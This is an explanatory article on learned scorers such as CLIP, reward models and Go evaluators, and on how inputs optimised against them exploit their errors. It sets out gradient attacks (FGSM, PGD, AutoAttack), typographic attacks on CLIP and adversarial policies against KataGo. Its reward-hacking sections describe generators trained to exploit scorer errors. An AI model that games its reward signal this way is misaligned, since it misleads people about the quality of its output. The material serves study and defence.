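# Adversarial examples and learned scoring models: is exploitation specific to self-supervised training?

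## Learned scoring models and inputs optimised against them

A learned scoring model, or scorer, is a trained neural network whose numerical output people use to judge, rank or reward inputs such as photographs, chatbot answers or board game positions. Scorers order search results, filter training data, choose the best of several drafts and provide the reward that other AI systems learn from. People use them because the quality they care about is usually slow and expensive to measure, while a network returns a number in a fraction of a second.

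A search for inputs that a learned model scores highly often ends at an input that lacks the quality the score is meant to measure. A well-known example is CLIP, a network OpenAI released in 2021 that rates how well an image matches a text. CLIP learned from images and captions gathered from the web, with no labels written for the purpose, and this way of training may be the cause. Alternatively, scorers of every kind may fail like this, whatever they learned from. Deciding between these explanations first requires definitions, because several different failures go by the same name.

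### The score and the quality it stands for

Let $s(x)$ be the number that a scorer returns for an input $x$, and let $q(x)$ be the intended quality, meaning the verdict that careful people would reach with enough time, or the fact where there is one. People build scorers because $q$ is known only for inputs that someone has checked, while anyone with the network can compute $s$ for any input.

An image classifier is the oldest example. It takes in pixel values and returns one number for each class on a fixed list; if $s$ is the number for "ostrich", then $q$ is whether the picture shows an ostrich. CLIP has no fixed list. It consists of two encoders, networks that each turn an input into a vector called an embedding. One encoder, $f$, takes images and the other, $g$, takes texts. The CLIP score of an image $x$ for a text $t$ is the cosine similarity of the two embeddings,

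$$s(x,t)=\frac{f(x)\cdot g(t)}{\|f(x)\|\,\|g(t)\|},$$

which runs from −1 to 1 and is highest when the vectors point the same way. Here $q$ is whether the text describes the image.

A reward model scores the output of a generator, most often a language model. People, or another AI system, compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and training fits a score to these choices. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), gives the standard method, a Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a judge prefers answer $a$ to answer $b$ is $\sigma(s(a)-s(b))$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The single score has to represent all of the intended quality, which may include truth, helpfulness and safety.

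Go programs descended from AlphaGo Zero contain a position evaluator, a network that returns a value between 0 and 1. *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) defines this value as the estimated win rate of the player to move. KataGo, a strong public program of this type, learns the value by playing against itself and predicting who will win. The quality $q$ is the result that sound play would bring, which does not depend on human opinion. Go is therefore a useful comparison, since its evaluators should be safe if scorers fail only because of sloppy captions or vague human preferences.

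In all four cases, the relevant quantity is the error $s(x)-q(x)$, with both terms on a common scale. Wang and colleagues call $q(x)-s(x)$ the proxy gap.

### Average error and the highest score

Developers test a scorer on ordinary inputs and report an average, such as the percentage correct or the correlation with human ratings. A search for high scores returns the highest-scoring input, so only the scorer's error on that input matters.

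A hypothetical scorer shows that a model can be accurate on average and still be wrong about the input it scores highest. Suppose that quality $q$ runs from 0 to 10 and that the score $s$ equals $q$ exactly, except on one input in a million, where $s$ is 100 whatever the quality. The average error is about 0.0001. A test set of 10,000 inputs has a 1% chance of containing a bad case, so the scorer will very likely show no errors on it. If we draw ten million inputs and keep the one with the highest score, the chance that none of them is a bad case is about 1 in 22,000. Otherwise, the input we keep is a bad case, and its score carries no information about its quality.

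Some errors do less harm. If quality and error were independent and normally distributed with the same spread, then on average half of the top-scoring input's lead over the mean score would come from error and half from real quality. That input would be worse than its score suggested but still good. Large errors on rare inputs make a scorer exploitable, and they barely affect its average error over ordinary inputs.

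An experiment by Justin Gilmer and colleagues closely resembles the made-up case. The essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes how they trained a network to tell apart points on two concentric spheres in a high-dimensional space, with radii 1 and 1.3. After a million training points, the network made no errors in ten million samples. Yet its decision boundary was an ellipsoid, and most of its axes wrongly ended inside the inner sphere or outside the outer one, so the network had to misclassify some points. A person would have noticed after a handful of examples that every point has length 1 or 1.3. The network learned a rule that was almost always right, which satisfied its training objective but is not reliable enough for anyone who plans to run a large search against it.

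### The discovery of adversarial examples

Drawing ten million inputs at random is an inefficient way to find a scorer's errors, and researchers knew of better ways before deep learning. A taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from the US standards institute NIST (2025) cites 2004 work by Dalvi and colleagues, and separately by Lowd and Meek, showing that inputs could be crafted to fool spam filters built on linear classifiers. In 2013, Battista Biggio and colleagues and Christian Szegedy and colleagues independently used gradients to find such inputs efficiently.

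Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, gave them the name adversarial examples. In the broad sense an adversarial example is any input that someone has made in order to cause a model error. In the narrow sense, which is theirs, it is a normal input changed so slightly that people judge it the same. Their procedure took a correctly classified image $x$ and a wrong label $l$, and looked for the smallest change $r$ that made the classifier answer $l$:

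$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to } f(x+r)=l \text{ and } x+r\in[0,1]^m .$$

Here $f$ is the classifier and $m$ is the number of pixel values. Solving this exactly is impractical for a neural network, so they used L-BFGS, a standard optimiser, to minimise a weighted sum of the size of $r$ and the network's loss for the label $l$. They adjusted the weight until the label changed.

"Intriguing properties of neural networks" reports that small changes to the input caused misclassification in every network tested and for every image. Changes that are hard to see made AlexNet, the leading image classifier of the day, label a series of unrelated pictures as ostriches. On handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1, an average distortion of about 0.06 reduced a small network's accuracy to zero. The same network still classified about half the digits correctly after random noise with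 a standard deviation of 1 had made them hardly readable for people, so it tolerated random noise far better than changes chosen to fool it.

Two of the systems in that paper bear on the question about training: a digit classifier built on an autoencoder, a network that learns features by reconstructing its input, and a car detector built on a network with about a billion parameters that had learned its features from about ten million unlabelled YouTube images. Adversarial examples fooled both. The autoencoder version needed a somewhat larger distortion, 0.086 against 0.058 and 0.065 for two networks trained on labels throughout, and Szegedy and colleagues thought it the most resilient, though not immune. This is suggestive at best, because the last stage of each system was a classifier trained on labels, so neither isolates the effect of learning without them. Still, the first paper already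 showed the weakness both in networks trained entirely on labels and in systems whose features were learned without them.

The effect also appeared across separately trained networks. The same group split the digit data into two halves and trained networks on each. Adversarial examples made for one network, with the distortion enlarged to 0.1, caused errors 98% of the time in a differently built network trained on the same half, and 43% of the time in a network trained on the other half. Random noise of that size caused errors less than 3% of the time. The group tentatively suggested that adversarial examples are so rare that a test set never contains one, yet so densely scattered that one lies near almost every test image.

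### One step along the gradient

A year later Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the slow optimisation with a single step. Training a network requires the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights. The same calculation also gives the gradient with respect to the input, which is to say, how the loss would respond to a small change in each pixel. Their fast gradient sign method moves every pixel by the same amount $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss:

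$$x' = x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $y$ for the correct label and $L$ for the loss. Someone who wants a high score instead of a wrong label puts $s(x)$ in the place of $L$.

Why should so crude a step do anything? Their answer was that a linear function of many inputs is already enough. Take a score that is a weighted sum of pixel values, $s(x)=\sum_i w_i x_i$, over an image of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour channels. That makes 150,528 values, each between 0 and 1. Let every weight be $+m$ or $-m$. Now change each value by 1/255, the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record, always in the direction of the weight's sign. Each change adds $m/255$ to the score, nothing cancels, and the total is

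$$150{,}528\times \frac{m}{255}\approx 590\,m .$$

If a coin toss decides the direction of each change, the contributions mostly cancel. Their sum has mean zero and standard deviation

$$\sqrt{150{,}528}\times\frac{m}{255}\approx 1.5\,m .$$

The deliberate step moves no pixel further than random jitter does, but its effect is larger by a factor equal to the square root of the number of values, about 388 here. Someone testing the scorer with random jitter would therefore see an effect this large only in an event 388 standard deviations out. For a digit image of 28 by 28 pixels, the ratio is only 28. Higher resolution makes the problem worse because the total effect of the deliberate step grows in proportion to the number of values, while the visible change to each one stays the same.

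Goodfellow and colleagues confirmed the effect on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on the original images and 99% after one step with $\varepsilon=0.25$. This step is large, but the digits stay legible because they are nearly pure black and white. Deep networks were also vulnerable to the same step. One of the multilayer digit classifiers they tested got 89.4% of the altered images wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

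That success does not show that deep networks fail because they are nearly linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports direct measurements of how networks behave between an image and its altered copy. The explanation requires the two to lie in the same linear region, but they did not, and the network was markedly less linear in the attack direction than in a random one. The worked example proves that having many dimensions is enough to produce adversarial examples. It does not establish that this is the cause of failures in a particular deep network, and rival explanations exist.

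### Many steps, a budget and a standard test

If the function is curved, several small steps do better than one large one. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, repeats the step and keeps the result within bounds:

$$x^{(k+1)}=\Pi_{x+\mathcal S}\Big(x^{(k)}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{(k)},y)\big)\Big).$$

The set $\mathcal S$ contains the changes the attacker may make, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ maps any point outside the allowed region to the nearest point inside it. In the most common setting, no pixel may change by more than $\varepsilon$, the perturbation budget, which papers often write as a fraction over 255. The projection then clips each pixel to within $\varepsilon$ of its original value. Other settings limit the total squared change or the number of pixels changed.

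Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made PGD the usual test. They started it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the runs ended at different points with very similar losses. They conjectured from this that an attack using only gradients would not do much better than PGD. They did not rule out isolated points with a far higher loss.

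PGD needs the network's weights, which attackers may not have. NIST calls an attack white-box if the attacker knows the whole system, black-box if the attacker can do little more than submit inputs and read the outputs, and gray-box if the attacker's knowledge is in between. Limiting attackers to black-box access offers less protection than it might seem to, because they can still estimate gradients from the returned scores, or search along the decision boundary if they get only labels. Recent methods often need fewer than 1,000 queries. Attackers can also build an adversarial example on their own substitute network and rely on it transferring to the target, a tendency Szegedy's group noticed in 2013.

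A defence also has to be tested against an attack that works properly, and for years many were not. Defences are usually judged by robust accuracy, the share of inputs that a model still gets right under a stated attack, as opposed to clean accuracy, which is measured on unaltered inputs. A weak attack inflates robust accuracy. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) shows that multiplying all of a classifier's outputs by a large constant leaves its decisions unchanged but shrinks the gradient of the usual loss until the computer rounds it to zero. PGD then has no direction to follow, so the model looks robust. One published defence had nearly this property, and dividing its outputs by a constant was enough to expose the problem.

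Croce and Hein's remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks in a fixed configuration that needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that set their step size automatically, and one of these uses a loss that is unaffected by rescaling the logits. The third, FAB, also uses gradients, while the fourth, Square Attack, is a black-box search that doesn't, so flat gradients do not stop it. Croce and Hein tested more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers with AutoAttack. In all but two cases, robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported, and for 13 models it dropped by more than 10%.

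AutoAttack has remained the standard, although its inventors offered it only as a minimal test. A fixed set of attacks cannot replace an adaptive attack, which is designed with full knowledge of the defence. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, add that testing at a single perturbation budget, $\varepsilon$, gives a partial picture. When they varied the budget for a set of defended models on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, 17 defences moved by at least five places in the ranking. Claims of robustness are therefore hard to interpret unless they state $\varepsilon$.

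### Three forms of exploitation

The last three sections cover only normal inputs with small changes. A scorer in use faces two other kinds of search, which differ in their starting points and constraints.

| | Slightly changed input | Fooling input | Trained generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A normal input | Noise, a blank or something unrelated | A network that already produces ordinary outputs |
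| Constraint | Stay within ε of the start | Only that the input be valid | What the generator can produce, often with a penalty for drifting |
| Optimiser | Gradient steps or random search on one input | Gradient steps or random search on one input | Training of the generator's weights |

The small budget is a proxy for keeping $q$ the same, and it need not involve pixels. Every change to a Go board is visible, so Lan and colleagues let the attacker add one or two stones that don't change who is winning, as judged by a program with a much deeper search. In 58% of the AlphaGo Zero games they tested, two such stones were enough to make KataGo, searching 50 simulations per move, play a losing move. Amateur players shown the examples agreed in 90% of cases that the move was plainly inferior.

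A fooling input is one that a model scores highly even though people find it meaningless or unrelated. Researchers have produced such images for ordinary photograph classifiers and for CLIP. To make one, an attacker can run PGD without the projection onto $x+\mathcal S$, requiring only that pixel values stay between 0 and 1. In the linear example, if the attacker starts from uniform grey and pushes every value to 0 or 1 according to the sign of its weight, the score rises by 75,264$m$, more than 127 times the gain from the step of 1/255. If the weights have no visible pattern, the result looks like static. The attacker has no original image whose quality must be preserved, so $q$ is low throughout.

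When the optimiser trains a generator, it searches over the generator's weights. Training raises the average score of the generator's outputs, usually minus a penalty for moving away from the initial model. Reinforcement learning can do this using only the scores, without gradients from the scorer. The generator learns a tendency that raises its score even on prompts that were not in its training. If this tendency exploits the scorer's errors while the intended quality stalls or falls, it is called reward hacking.

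Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. They proved that this holds across all randomised policies, meaning randomised rules for choosing actions, only if the proxy or the true reward is constant. Practically every scorer is hackable by that standard, so this test is a poor guide to which scorers will cause trouble.

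*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) instead defines reward hacking relative to a base policy, the ordinary behaviour that the designers had in mind. A proxy is reasonable if it correlates with the true reward on the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leads to a lower true reward than the base policy achieved. This is stricter than common usage, which also counts cases where quality merely stalls. In one simulation, the true aim is to cut commuting time and the proxy is average vehicle speed. The proxy correlates with the true reward among typical human drivers, but optimisation breaks the correlation and leaves the true reward below its starting point. The definition allows the proxy to be wrong by any amount in situations that the base policy rarely or never reaches. As with the one-in-a-million scorer,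 optimisation can find these rare errors, though here through a generator rather than ten million draws.

All three forms are searches that select for $s$, which is the sum of $q$ and the error $s-q$. The search cannot separate the two parts, so it increases whichever is easier to increase. When the input can change only slightly, $q$ cannot change, so any gain in $s$ has to be error. A generator can raise $s$ for a while by improving its output, before the error becomes easier to increase than $q$.

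The three forms expose different errors in the scorer, though, so a defence may cover only some of them. Training on slightly altered photographs corrects the scorer near photographs but doesn't guarantee correct scores on static. Penalising a generator's drift doesn't stop a person from editing the input directly, and a filter that rejects noisy images won't catch a fluent but empty answer. High robust accuracy under AutoAttack is therefore evidence of robustness to small changes to normal inputs, but not to the other two forms.

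A repair can fail to stop the next attack even when both attacks take the same form. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent against a frozen copy of KataGo. They rewarded it for winning games, not for a high value estimate, so the case resembles the trained generator but is not a pure instance of it. The first opponent won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search by leading it to pass too early. The team then added a hard-coded rule against early passes and trained again. The new opponent found a quite different weakness, involving groups of stones that form a ring. It won all 1,048 games against the patched program without search and 95.7% against a version with enough search to be superhuman, although both opponents lose to human amateurs.

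KataGo's developer later added positions from such attacks to the program's training data. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a further attack still produced an opponent that won 56% of its games against the retrained program, which searched 65,536 positions per move. The earlier attack won more often against the undefended version, so the training reduced the vulnerability but did not eliminate it.

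## Where CLIP stands between supervised and self-supervised learning

In self-supervised learning, the training targets come from the data itself, so nobody has to label it. A developer hides a word in a sentence and trains a network to predict it, or crops the same photograph twice and trains a network to give both crops similar embeddings. *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) defines the approach by pretext tasks built on unlabelled inputs. The term describes how a network is trained, whatever its architecture. A ResNet-50, which is a standard convolutional network, and a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, can each learn from human labels, from captions or from photographs alone. The choice among these changes the network's weights but not its layers.

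Developers can choose a model's training signal, loss and read-out separately, but the suggestion that CLIP is exploitable because it is self-supervised conflates the three. The training signal is the information used to correct the network, which may be human labels, paired captions, preferences or the inputs alone. The loss is the formula that turns this signal into a number to minimise. It may be contrastive, or it may be the ordinary cross-entropy of a classifier, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. The read-out is how the model produces a score, either as the cosine similarity of two encoders' embeddings or through an output layer with its own trained weights.

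### How CLIP learns

For *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), Radford, Kim and colleagues collected 400 million images with accompanying text from the public internet. They looked for pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 queries, mostly common words and phrases from Wikipedia, and kept at most 20,000 pairs per query. CLIP's image encoder was a ResNet or a vision transformer, depending on the version, and its text encoder was a transformer. Both started from random weights.

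Each training step begins with a batch of $N = 32{,}768$ pairs and a random square crop of every image. A linear layer after each encoder brings image and text embeddings to the same number of dimensions, and the program scales every embedding to length 1. It then computes the cosine similarity $s_{ij}$ of every image $i$ with every text $j$. That makes about 1.07 billion similarities, of which only the 32,768 with $i=j$ belong to real pairs. The loss is

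$$L=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j}e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j}e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right].$$

Minimising the first term makes each image's own text the most probable of the $N$ texts, and minimising the second makes each text's own image the most probable of the $N$ images. Gradient descent adjusts both encoders and the temperature $\tau$, which sets how sharply probability responds to similarity.

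The temperature started at 0.07, and the team did not let it fall below 0.01. At 0.01, an image's own text gets 99% of the probability once its cosine similarity is 0.15 higher than that of each of the 32,767 other texts. That lead is small on a scale from −1 to 1, so training does little to widen the gap between right and wrong texts beyond it.

### Captions as classes

An ordinary classifier computes a feature vector $h(x)$ and gives class $k$ the probability

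$$p(k\mid x)=\frac{e^{w_k\cdot h(x)+b_k}}{\sum_{m}e^{w_m\cdot h(x)+b_m}},$$

where the weights $w_k$ and the biases $b_k$ make up its output layer. Now let $h(x)$ be CLIP's image embedding at length 1, let $w_k$ be the embedding of text $k$ at length $1/\tau$, and set the biases to zero. The probability is then exactly the fraction inside CLIP's first term. That term is cross-entropy, with the captions of the batch as the classes. Radford and colleagues make the same observation: each training step amounts to a classification problem with 32,768 classes and one example of each.

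The equivalence also holds after training. In zero-shot classification, which requires no further training, a user writes a text such as "A photo of a dog." for each class and embeds it once. The embeddings serve as the weights of a linear classifier on top of the image encoder. The best CLIP model correctly classified 76.2% of the images in ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, this way. It matched the original ResNet-50 without using any of the 1.28 million labelled training images. An attacker can treat zero-shot CLIP like any other image classifier, because PGD needs only the gradient of a class score with respect to the pixels, which can be computed for both.

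CLIP still differs from a classifier trained with plain cross-entropy. *Unified Contrastive Learning in Image-Text-Label Space* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2022) lists the changes that would turn a contrastive loss like CLIP's into cross-entropy. The text encoder must be replaced by a table with one learned vector per class and a bias, the batch must be large enough to contain every class, and the temperature and the scaling of embeddings to length 1 must be removed. CLIP's loss also has a second term, in which each text is matched against the images in the batch. These differences all concern the loss or the read-out, not who supplied the targets.

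Yang and colleagues also changed the training signal and kept the rest. They took labelled image collections, turned each class name into a text, and trained an image encoder and a text encoder on the resulting pairs. Many images in a batch then share a class, so their loss counts every image with the right label as a match. When every pair has its own label, the loss reduces to CLIP's. The same network, form of loss and read-out can therefore be supervised or not, depending on what the caption field contains.

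### Why researchers disagree about the label

Radford and colleagues call CLIP's signal natural-language supervision and contrast it with self-supervised methods, most of which learn embeddings with no link to language. They also note that earlier work used these terms inconsistently. Four groups had learned image features from accompanying text, but one called its method unsupervised, another self-supervised, another weakly supervised and another supervised. The method called unsupervised was ConVIRT, which CLIP simplifies.

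Later papers have also classified CLIP inconsistently. *SLIP* (2021) combines "language supervision", meaning CLIP's training, with "image self-supervision", treating the two as separate. Gupta, Akhtar and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning Leads to Higher Adversarial Susceptibility*, cite CLIP as an example of contrastive self-supervised learning. Santurkar, Dubois and colleagues (2022), in *Is a Caption Worth a Thousand Images?*, use both terms, describing the objective as self-supervised and the captions as language supervision.

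In their survey *Self-Supervised Multimodal Learning*, Zong, Mac Aodha and Hospedales (2023) explain the disagreement over whether CLIP is self-supervised. They write that, strictly speaking, CLIP is supervised metric learning, because it learns a measure of similarity from matched images and text, and the matching is the supervision. People call it self-supervised because huge numbers of these pairs already exist on the web, so nobody has to pay for annotation.

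Whether annotators were paid to produce the training targets matters for planning a budget, but it makes no difference to the gradient. How well captions describe images could matter for exploitation, and many describe them badly. Radford and colleagues found camera file names in place of titles in a large Flickr collection, and Santurkar and colleagues observe that people who post photographs seldom describe what anyone can see in them. If CLIP's training signal does make it easier to exploit, noisy captions are a more plausible cause than the absence of paid annotators. Paired captions are best treated as a separate kind of signal, between labels and no labels.

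### Sorting the other models

SimCLR, which learns from images alone, has the same form of loss as CLIP, but it pairs two randomly altered copies of one photograph instead of an image and its caption. The alterations are cropping, colour distortion and blurring. *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (2020), which introduced SimCLR, calls the loss "normalized temperature-scaled cross entropy". MoCo is also contrastive, and its first version drew the non-matching images from a queue of earlier ones. BYOL and DINO are self-supervised but not contrastive, since they use no non-matching pairs. *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (2021) describes how DINO trains a student network to predict a teacher network's output for another view of the same image, using a standard cross-entropy loss.

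Labels can steer a contrastive loss as well. Khosla, Teterwak and colleagues (2020), in *Supervised Contrastive Learning*, use for each altered image $i$ the loss

$$-\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p\in P(i)}\log\frac{e^{z_i\cdot z_p/\tau}}{\sum_{a\neq i}e^{z_i\cdot z_a/\tau}},$$

where the $z$ are embeddings of length 1 and $P(i)$ contains every other image in the batch with the same label. If $P(i)$ contains only the second view of the same photograph, this is SimCLR's loss. The labels enter nowhere else until the encoder is finished, when Khosla and colleagues freeze it and train a linear classifier on top.

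Luthra, Yang and Galanti (2025), in *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning is Approximately Supervised Contrastive Learning*, compared a label-free contrastive loss with a version that uses labels to avoid pushing apart images of the same class. They proved that, with $C$ classes of equal size, the two losses differ by at most $\log(1+e^2/(C-1))$ for any encoder. The bound is about 0.007 for a thousand classes but 0.6 for ten, so the guarantee is much weaker for a dataset with few classes, such as CIFAR-10. The bound also holds for any division into equal classes, including a random one, so it cannot explain on its own why such networks group images as people do. It also doesn't imply that the two losses produce equally robust networks.

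Preference-trained scorers usually begin as something else. HPS and PickScore, which rate generated images against their prompts, are CLIP models that their developers fine-tuned on people's choices between images, and developers also use HPS as a reward for training generators. They keep CLIP's cosine read-out. A typical reward model for chatbot answers starts as a language model that learned to predict text, which is self-supervised, and then learns from preferences through a new output layer. Its Bradley–Terry probability can be rewritten as

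$$\sigma(s(a)-s(b))=\frac{e^{s(a)}}{e^{s(a)}+e^{s(b)}},$$

which is the fraction in CLIP's loss with two candidates instead of 32,768 and a temperature of 1.

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) treats dense retrievers, rerankers and reward models together. The dense retrievers embed a query and a passage separately and score the match by cosine similarity, as CLIP does with an image and a text. The rerankers process the query and passage jointly and output a relevance score. Both learn from one relevant passage and seven irrelevant ones per query, using a softmax cross-entropy loss. The reward models use the same loss with two candidates.

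| Model | Training signal | Loss | Read-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary image classifier | Labels | Cross-entropy over fixed classes | Trained output layer |
| Supervised contrastive learning | Labels | Contrastive | Output layer, added afterwards |
| Dense text retriever | Relevance labels | Contrastive | Cosine similarity |
| CLIP | Paired captions | Contrastive | Cosine similarity |
| HPS, PickScore | Captions, then preferences | Contrastive, then cross-entropy over the compared images | Cosine similarity |
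| Reward model on a language model | The text itself, then preferences | Word prediction, then two-way cross-entropy | Trained output layer |
| SimCLR, MoCo | None | Contrastive | Output layer, added afterwards |
| BYOL, DINO | None | Agreement with a second network | Output layer, added afterwards |

CLIP and an ordinary image classifier differ in all three columns, so comparing them cannot show which difference causes a gap in robustness. Other pairs are more useful because they differ mainly in one column. SimCLR and supervised contrastive learning differ only in the signal, and Gupta and colleagues found the supervised version more robust on CIFAR-10. Supervised contrastive learning and an ordinary classifier use the same labels and differ mainly in the loss. A retriever and a reranker differ mainly in the read-out if they start from comparable language models. The models in the last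 two rows are harder to compare because they don't score anything people care about until someone adds an output layer, which is normally trained on labels.

### What a fair test must hold fixed

Even the right pair of models must also match in size, data and training recipe, and public checkpoints usually do not. Gupta and colleagues concluded from public ImageNet models that contrastive self-supervision makes networks more fragile than supervised training does. Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, also used public models but found the self-supervised ones generally more robust. That advantage narrowed considerably when they fine-tuned the whole network for a new task instead of training only an output layer, so both models must also be adapted in the same way. *Does Target Alignment Mean Target Recovery?* (2026)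 tested CLIP encoders beside SigLIP, a similar model with a different contrastive loss, and acknowledges that objective, scale and recipe all changed together.

The models being compared need the same architecture because the effect of architecture on robustness is unsettled. *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (2021) reports that the apparent advantage of transformers over convolutional networks under attack disappeared once both were trained the same way. *RobustART* (2021) reports that transformers were more robust even with aligned training.

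Training data are harder to match, since CLIP was trained on about 300 times as many images as the usual ImageNet classifier. *Data or Language Supervision* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) matches them by training CLIP and DINO on the same 10 million images, with the same vision transformer and for the same 20 epochs. Only CLIP was given the captions. Linear classifiers on the two encoders reached 65.8% and 66.4% on ImageNet. Liu and colleagues did not attack these models, and the two differ in loss as well as in training signal, but they meet three of the requirements by matching in architecture, data and clean accuracy.

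Augmentation, the random alteration of training images, is hard to equalise across methods. *RobustART* reports that it lowers adversarial robustness in most cases, so comparisons should equalise it, but SimCLR gets its training signal from these alterations. When Santurkar and colleagues restricted both CLIP and SimCLR to CLIP's resizing and cropping, average accuracy on new tasks fell by 10% for CLIP and by 50% for SimCLR. They gave both methods SimCLR's stronger alterations instead. CLIP still had a separate text encoder and half as many non-matching examples per batch, so the match was close but not complete.

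Clean accuracy matters because it limits how far a model's accuracy can fall. If attacks take one model from 90% to 45% and another from 60% to 30%, the first loses more points, but both lose half their accuracy. Gupta and colleagues therefore report the drop as a share of clean accuracy. This is only a partial correction, since the images a weaker model gets right are probably the easier ones. Comparing two models with equal clean accuracy is a better test.

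Finally, both models must face the same attack at the same budget, and that budget must be neither too small nor too large to show a difference between them. Tamber and colleagues allowed up to 512 rounds of edits to a text because smaller budgets made their scorers look misleadingly robust. At the other extreme, PGD with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel reduced the accuracy of both the supervised and the self-supervised CIFAR-10 networks of Gupta and colleagues to 0%, whereas AutoAttack at 1/255 left enough correct answers to compare the networks.

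## How CLIP's score is exploited

In January 2021, a week after CLIP's release, Stanislav Fort attacked it as an ordinary classifier in *Adversarial examples for the OpenAI CLIP in its zero-shot classification regime*. He used the ten class names of CIFAR-10 as texts, which gave a clean accuracy of 87.37% with no further training. For each image, he picked a wrong class and changed the pixels along the gradient that increased that class's probability. Fewer than 100 steps usually raised the probability above 90%, and the altered images still looked much like the originals. This shows that such images are easy to find, but Fort did not fix a perturbation budget or report a success rate, so there is no robust accuracy to compare with other models'.

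Rewording the classes, which CLIP allows and an ordinary classifier does not, helped very little. An aeroplane image that Fort had altered to match "frog" also matched "toad". Another, altered to match "deer", matched "animal that lives in the forest and has antlers" better than a description of a flying vehicle, although such descriptions worked much less reliably than synonyms. Fort concluded that, to the network, the altered image resembles the whole concept of a deer. The synonym results, at least, have a simpler explanation. The text encoder places "frog" and "toad" close together, so an attack that moves the image's embedding towards "frog" also moves it towards "toad".

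Very small changes to images can make CLIP scores unreliable. *Text-to-Image Generation Via Energy-Based CLIP* (2024) describes a test on pictures from Imagic, which edits photographs to match a text. The attack changed each pixel by at most 2/255, raising the scores of bad images and lowering those of good ones. Afterwards, CLIP scored both the unedited photographs and noise above Imagic's edits.

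### Written words

In March 2021, Goh, Olah and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* an attack that needs only pen and paper, with no computation. They had found units inside CLIP that respond to a concept whether it appears as a photograph, a drawing or a written word, so they stuck handwritten labels on household objects. The labels often changed the classification. For example, CLIP classified an apple with a note reading "iPod" as an iPod. The researchers called this a typographic attack.

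Goh and colleagues measured the effect by printing a word at eight fixed places on each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The word "trash" covered less than 8% of the pixels and made CLIP classify 95.4% of the photographs as waste containers. Three dollar signs made it classify 36.4% as piggy banks. The team found some of these words by looking at what activated particular units, and others by trying short class names one after another.

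It is debatable whether an apple labelled "iPod" is an optimised input. The label came from a search through a short list of words, and an attacker could have chosen one without searching. The high score may not be an error either, since the word is plainly legible and "iPod" does describe part of the photograph. Fort's *Pixels still beat text* argues that a sticker should not count as a traditional adversarial attack. When Fort pasted the correct class name on each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, accuracy rose from 87.37% to 100%. Barely visible pixel changes then overrode the stickers as easily as they had overridden the objects. When he confined the changes to the sticker, however, attacks with the same size limit often failed. CLIP may recognise the word more robustly than the object, or the sticker may have given the attack too few pixels to work with.

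Studies of CLIP's internals support calling this a misreading. *Dyslexify* (2025) traces the effect to particular attention heads, the parts of a transformer that pass information between image patches. These heads, which are in the later layers, carry information about written text into the image embedding. Switching them off improved accuracy on photographs with misleading text by up to 22.06% and reduced accuracy on ordinary photographs by less than 1%. In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) located such heads without using labels and achieved gains of up to 46.9% across five versions of CLIP. The encoder had evidently recognised the object, but the written word had more influence on the result. This failure differs from giving a high score to an image in which people see nothing relevant.

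The training data strongly affect how much written words outweigh objects in CLIP's score. In *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) photographed 1,162 scenes containing an object and an unrelated word on a sticky note, then made each model choose between the two. Across 99 CLIP-like models, accuracy was on average 26 percentage points lower with the word visible than with it covered. One of OpenAI's CLIP models fell from 99% to 40%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Ten models with the same architecture and training method, but different collections of image-text pairs, ranged in accuracy from 68% to 92%. All ten used the same contrastive loss, so it cannot explain these differences.

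A scorer's faults can spread to models trained on the data it selects. One of the ten collections contains only pairs that an OpenAI CLIP model scored highly. The model trained on it reached 71%, compared with 89% for a model trained on the unfiltered pool. This is probably because images with their captions written in them score well, so the filter keeps them and the next model learns to rely even more on written words.

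### One image for many captions

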